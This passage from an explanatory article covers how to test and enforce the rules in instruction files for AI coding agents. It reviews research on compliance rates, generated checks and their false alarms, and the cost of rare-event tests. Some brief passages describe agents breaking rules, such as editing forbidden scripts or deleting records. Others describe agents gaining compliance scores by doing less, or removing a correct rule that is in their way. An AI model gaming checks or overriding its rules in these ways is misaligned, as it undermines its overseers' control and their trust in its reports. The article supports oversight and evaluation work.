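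Zhang and colleagues also compared whole sets of rules. Three rule files picked at random from public collections raised success from 50.0 to 63.8 percent, the same as the researchers' own best-practice rules. All seven sets they tried did better than no rules, which they consider modest evidence that rules help whatever they contain. However, all seven comparisons use the same single set of runs without rules, so bad luck in those runs would make every rule set look good. In their next experiment, the agent solved 60.3 percent of the same tasks without rules, averaged over three attempts, and only two of the seven rule sets beat that figure.

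Their suggestion that the presence of rules matters more than their content shouldn't be applied to a project-specific rule like "Run the tests with `make test-all`". The experiments left out such rules, which made up 64.9 percent of the 25,532 rules in the collected files, and measured whether the agent solved the task, not whether it followed the rule. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the tests checked the behaviour that the rule required, and the rule's content accounted for almost all of the effect.

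### Cost and realistic tasks

Zhang and colleagues paid about $2,000 for their runs, or 40 cents each. At that price, 29 runs with an instruction and 29 without it would cost about $23, and the 864 runs for comparing two similar wordings would cost about $350. A team can afford the smaller test for its most important rules, but not the larger one for every line. It can save money by starting with seven runs of each version and doing the rest only if the result would matter. For a rule like the one about migrations, the team can also stop a run as soon as the agent edits a forbidden script.

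Writing the tasks may take more work than running them. The project's history is a good source of tasks, since a developer can restore an earlier version of the code and give the agent a request that the team once handled itself. Such tasks resemble the team's work more closely than a public benchmark does. Jarmak warns that more runs cannot make up for tasks that leave out important cases, because extra runs only make the results more precise for the cases that are included.

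Test sessions are usually shorter than real ones, which probably makes instructions look more effective than they are. In McMillan's experiment, adherence to instructions declined as a session went on, so a test that ends after one function would miss most of the failures. At least some test tasks should therefore be long enough to fill a normal session.

Tasks designed to tempt the agent have the opposite bias and overstate how often it breaks a rule. If it breaks the migrations rule in 10 percent of such tasks, but only one real session in 50 involves an old migration script, it will break the rule in about one session in 500. The team needs the 10 percent figure to compare versions of the rule and the one-in-500 figure to decide how much effort the rule deserves.

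### Rules for rare events

Some instructions apply so rarely that ordinary test tasks may never trigger them. "If a release fails, run `make rollback`" might matter in one session out of 500. A team testing it on randomly chosen tasks would need about 1,500 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failed release.

It is better to cause a failed release on purpose, so that every run tests the rule. In a copy of the project, a developer can replace the release command with one that always stops with an error, and replace `make rollback` with a harmless command that records its use. The failures should be realistic and varied, such as a lost connection or a release that stops halfway, because an agent may recognise one as a failed release and not the other. Some should also happen late in a long session, when the instruction is far back in the context.

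Such tests still can't show that a rule is safe enough when a single failure would be a disaster. An agent that has passed 299 staged tests of the rule "Never delete customer records" could still have a true failure rate close to 1 percent. If a company's agents encounter situations like those tested 1,000 times a year, they could delete records about ten times. The company therefore also needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model following the rule.

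## Turning instructions into enforced checks

A program that scores test runs can also enforce rules in real sessions. For the rule about `migrations/`, it would reject any edit to a script from the main branch. The rule stays in the instruction file so that the agent can plan with it in mind, and the program catches the cases the agent overlooks. Agents follow a rule less often as a session goes on, as McMillan found, but a program applies it the same way to every change.

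A developer can write a few such checks by hand. For a file with dozens of rules this is a lot of work, so several researchers have had language models write the checks.

### From a sentence to a program

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a tool that turns a whole instruction file into checks. The first version of the paper appeared in March 2026, and a later revision added an experiment with agents. The tool works in five steps:

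1. It parses the file into a tree of headings and the lines under them. If "Use pytest" comes under "Backend" and "Testing", the tree preserves the fact that the line applies only to backend tests.
2. A language model rewrites each line as a constraint that makes sense alone, in this case a rule to use pytest for all backend tests.
3. The model assigns the constraint to one of four types of check.
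4. It writes the check and saves it in a file that developers can read and correct.
5. The checks run while the agent works, and each violation goes back to the agent with the rule it broke.

The table gives the four types, with examples from the instructions for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor:

| Type of check | Share | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 28% | Searches the structure of the code for a pattern | No parentheses around a single parameter |
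| Process | 26% | Intercepts a command before it runs | Never run `npm run compile` |
| Architecture, exact | 20% | Examines imports and file locations | New files only in certain folders |
| Architecture, by judgement | 26% | Asks a model about the change, and only warns | Don't use another component's storage keys |

If the agent types `npm run compile`, a small program also named `npm` receives the command before the real one does. It blocks the command and prints the reason, which the agent reads like any other tool result.

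Sharma ran the tool on the instruction files of 723 popular repositories. It extracted 48,921 pieces of text and turned them into 46,316 checks, about 64 per repository. All but one of the generated programs had valid syntax, but this shows only that they can run.

The high yield is a warning sign, because Zarzycki classified only about half of the statements in such files as rules. ContextCov evidently also treated many descriptions as rules. For example, VS Code's instructions list four subfolders of `workbench/` and what each contains. ContextCov turned this list into a check that rejects a file in any other subfolder, so a developer with a good reason to add a fifth would have to change the check first.

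ContextCov interprets ambiguous instructions strictly. "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project, even if the developer who wrote it meant only one folder. Sharma accepts the resulting false alarms because they push developers to write more precise instructions.

### Compliance with and without the checks

The later experiment used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from 12 Python projects. It compared ContextCov with giving the agent the instructions alone and with having a model review the work against them. Compliance was 88.3 percent with ContextCov, 67.0 percent with the better of these alternatives and 50.3 percent with the other.

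Agents with the checks also solved slightly more tasks, 57.3 percent against 53.0 and 52.3. The lead over the nearest alternative is 13 tasks and could be due to chance, but the checks don't seem to have hindered the work. Sharma concludes that having models check their own compliance is inefficient. ContextCov needs a model mainly to write the checks, and most of them then run as ordinary programs. The quarter that rely on judgement still need a model each time they run, and the agent has to try again whenever a violation is sent back.

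The compliance figures are weaker evidence than they appear because ContextCov's own checks determined what counted as compliance. Agents using ContextCov saw the check results as they worked and could correct their code. The other agents were checked only after they finished, so they could not adjust to any odd reading of an ambiguous instruction. The checks also make mistakes. A language model judged 82.8 percent of a sample of 384 reported violations to be real. An agent that satisfies a mistaken check scores higher without following the instruction any better. A model also wrote the instruction files for projects that lacked one, so the experiment provides little evidence about the vague and outdated instructions that developers accumulate.

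Part of the gain is probably real, since other studies find that agents repair faults much better when an outside source points them out. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), giving agents a commercial checker's findings raised their repair rate for rule violations by 43 to 48 percentage points, counting only repairs that compiled. Counting all repairs, the gain was 47 to 58 points, so some repairs satisfied the checker but left code that didn't compile. Agents that reviewed a faultless change on their own usually edited it anyway. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked agents whether an implementation was correct, and the agents were right 53 percent of the time.

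### Testing a check before using it

The system in *TellOnce* vets each check more carefully. It learns rules from users' corrections, such as a request to preserve comments that explain a workaround, but it has the same problem translating rules into checks. A model proposes a check together with three to nine test cases. Some obey the rule, some break it, and the rule doesn't apply to at least one. In a separate call, a model labels the cases without seeing the expected answers and judges whether the check preserves the rule's meaning. The system activates the check only if the labels match the expected answers and the check gets every case right. It can revise a failed proposal up to three times.

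Each rule has one of four outcomes:

- A program tests it, if it is as simple as a word limit.
- A model judges it against written criteria.
- It remains as guidance without a check, if it is clear but no check passes validation.
- It stays inactive, if its meaning is ambiguous, and the agent never sees it.

In the trial where 19 of 31 rules could not be checked, 8 of the other 12 received a check that passed all its cases. This yield is much lower than ContextCov's, but probably more realistic.

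The two systems treat ambiguous rules in opposite ways, and neither way suits an instruction file very well. Reading a rule strictly blocks good work, while leaving it inactive deprives an agent of guidance it might have understood by guessing. Whoever wrote the rule is usually a colleague, so it is better to ask them what it means.

*TellOnce*'s checks also improved results compared with giving agents the rules as text alone. One test used ClawArena, a benchmark in which agents answer questions and do tasks as the files in their workspace change. Simulated users had earlier taught the system their preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol violated at least one preference on 55.5 percent of the questions when given the relevant rules as text, and on 39.2 percent with checks and revisions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate fell from 84.7 to 68.8 percent. On travel-planning tasks, where the text alone already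 worked well, the gain was at most 2.7 points.

Here the evaluator scored the finished answers without access to the system's own verdicts, so this is better evidence than ContextCov's. It isn't fully independent, because GPT-6 Luna was both the checker and the evaluator.

### When a rule doesn't apply

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses rules compiled into checks to evaluate agents rather than correct them. Its benchmark, SWE-CC, draws on the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects, including a few instruction files for agents. Claude Opus 5 extracted 1,759 rules from this documentation. The researchers dropped recommendations and rules that could not be checked from the agents' work, leaving 823 mandatory rules. Claude then wrote a checker for each one.

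Each checker has one part that finds whatever the rule applies to and another that tests it. For example, the mathematics library SymPy limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, so its checker collects the agent's commits and measures their first lines. If the agent made no commits, the checker reports "not applicable" rather than a pass. If the evidence is incomplete, for instance because a file can't be parsed, it gives no verdict.

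Keeping these results apart changes the scores a lot. In a typical run, only about a quarter of a project's rules applied. In one harness, agents that had to find the rules themselves followed about 56 percent of the rules that applied. Counting every inapplicable rule as a pass would have raised that score to about 89 percent (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.56). An agent can also raise its compliance score by doing less. Dang and colleagues describe a one-line commit that triggered 6 rules and passed them all, and a fuller contribution that triggered 24 and passed 23. The second scores lower but is probably more useful, so they also report the share of rules triggered.

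They tested four models in two harnesses on 500 tasks. In one setting the agents received only the location of the documentation, and in the other they had a local file with all the rules. The ranges show the compliance rates in the two harnesses:

| Model | Agent has to find the rules | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.3–63.8% | 67.7–71.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.9–56.3% | 65.3–66.8% |
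| Kimi K2.5 | 55.9–57.2% | 56.9–62.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.8–55.3% | 67.5–67.6% |

The last column is closer to using an instruction file. In the other setting, agents retrieved text from the documentation in only 12.6 percent of runs. Even with the file, they broke roughly a third of the rules that applied, though all four models are smaller or older than the best ones now available. Having the rules helped most with commit messages, where compliance in one harness rose from 60 to 87 percent. Compliance was lowest for rules about AI-assisted contributions, at 27 percent with the file. The test setup partly explains that low figure, because some of these rules require a person to certify having read the change, and no person took part in the runs.

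The checkers are imperfect too. Dang and colleagues label 294 of the 823 checkers exact and 529 approximate. Django is a framework for building websites, and its rule is that commit messages use the past tense. The checker tests for a verb that ends in *-ed* or is on a list of 118 irregular forms. Its results matched a reader's judgment on 3,647 of 3,661 messages, but it wrongly rejected "Doc'd", for example. Two engineers reviewed 150 of the 823 checkers and accepted about 87 percent, after weighting for the size of each project. The faults were mostly in the checkers' first part, which selected more than the rule covered.

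### A check can enforce a mistake

Most projects want commit messages in the imperative, as in "Add truncation", so a checker written from habit would reject the messages Django asks for. A checker that accurately enforces a wrong instruction does the same kind of damage.

Suppose someone turns the outdated instruction "Store prices as floating-point numbers" into a check for the orders service. An agent that looks at the surrounding code and sensibly uses whole cents will fail the check, read the error message and switch to floating-point numbers. Agents obey most outdated instructions even without a check, but in Xu and Wu's experiment Claude Code usually made an exception for instructions about money. The check would remove that exception and make the instruction look sound, because every new module would pass.

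A simple calculation shows when enforcement pays. Let *q* be the share of lines that are wrong, *b* the benefit of following a correct line and *h* the harm of following a wrong one. If checks raise the rate at which agents follow both kinds of line by *d*, the net gain per line is

*d* × [(1 − *q*)*b* − *qh*].

Enforcement has a net benefit only if the share of wrong lines, *q*, is less than *b*/(*b* + *h*), where *b* is the benefit of following a correct line and *h* is the harm of following a wrong one. If *h* is four times *b*, fewer than a fifth of the lines can be wrong. More effective checks (a higher *d*) increase the gain or loss but don't change this limit.

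Sharma points out that a blocked action can also expose a bad instruction. Either the agent was wrong or the instruction needs an update, and the project benefits from finding out. But somebody has to look at the block, and an unattended agent may just comply. Sharma suggests the agent could propose a correction to the instruction file. A person should approve it, since the agent might remove a correct rule that is in its way. In *TellOnce*, the agent can appeal a verdict with evidence, and a successful appeal leaves the stored rule unchanged.

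Running a new check on the existing code before the check can block anything is an easy precaution. When Sharma did this, 24 percent of ContextCov's checks found at least one violation. Sharma treats these as departures from the instructions, but the instructions may equally be at fault, and existing code already breaks many rules when they are written. Whoever wrote the instruction should therefore look at the violations first. If the instruction describes a migration, the check should cover only new or changed code, as Dang and colleagues' checkers do for formatting rules.

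A check that was right at first also needs a way to expire. ContextCov identifies each constraint by a hash of its headings and text, so it regenerates the check when somebody edits the instruction. That doesn't help when the code changes under an unedited instruction, so a changed hash of the code should also reduce the check to a warning until someone confirms that the instruction still applies.

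### Instructions that resist translation

Dang and colleagues left out any rule whose failure condition needed a word such as "reasonably" or "appropriate". That standard would exclude "Keep functions reasonably short" but allow "no function longer than 50 lines". Replacing a sensible rule with a number that is easy to check can make the rule worse, because the number may not match what the team wants.

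Some clear rules can be followed or broken without leaving evidence in the agent's work, such as a rule to discuss large changes with a colleague first. Others depend on a fact the checker can't access, such as whether a change is somebody's first contribution.

Some rules can't be checked from the finished code alone. A test for a bug fix has to fail on the old code and pass on the new, so the checker needs both versions. Checking that the agent ran tests before a commit requires a record of its commands. In SWE-CC runs that solved their task, 50.3 percent of the violations occurred during the work, and a check of only the final patch would have missed them.

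The most common specific subject Zarzycki found in ordinary instruction files was verification before the agent declares its work done, which appeared in 49.7 percent of repositories. A program can confirm from the record that the agent ran `make test`, but not that it ran the right tests for the change. Rules about format are much easier to check. Of the files with rules on commit messages, 36.7 percent required Conventional Commits, a standard layout that a program can test from the message alone.

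### When a tool should replace the sentence

A formatter that corrects indentation automatically can replace the written instruction about it, and the same is true of many of the style rules that dos Santos and colleagues found.

An existing linter is usually better than a newly generated program, because many people already use its rules and report mistakes. *Still Manual?* (2026) uses a language model to translate written coding standards into linter settings. The model first separates the rules from the examples and explanations and puts the rules in a structured form. It then finds the matching settings, chooses their options and converts the result into the linter's format.

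Hooks can replace an instruction to perform a routine action. For example, a hook can run `make test` before every commit, without relying on the agent to do it. The instruction is then unnecessary, unless the agent needs the command earlier in its work.

For rules that need judgement, a second model can review the result, and Anthropic offers hooks that call one. OpenAI recommends tests and linters for whatever a program can decide, and written review rules for the rest. In its main evaluation, reviewers with a project's rules found 98 percent of the required problems, while those without them found 58.3 percent. These figures don't include false alarms. Programmatic checks and model review can also work together. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product without hand-written code. According to a commentary on that work, also titled *Harness Engineering*,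 the team monitored its architectural rules with custom linters, structural tests and agents.

For the orders service, the choices could be:

| Line | Enforcement | Keep the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Use 4-space indentation | Formatter, with an exception for old files in `src/db/` | No |
| Run the tests before every commit | Hook that runs `make test` | Only if the agent should also test earlier |
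| Never edit a script in `migrations/` once it is on the main branch | Check on the changed files | Yes, with the reason |
| `src/db/` holds the code that reads and writes the database | None, unless the team also means it as a rule | Yes |

The agent needs the sentence about `migrations/` to decide how to approach the task. Without it, the agent could build a whole change around editing an old script, fail the check at the end and have to start again.
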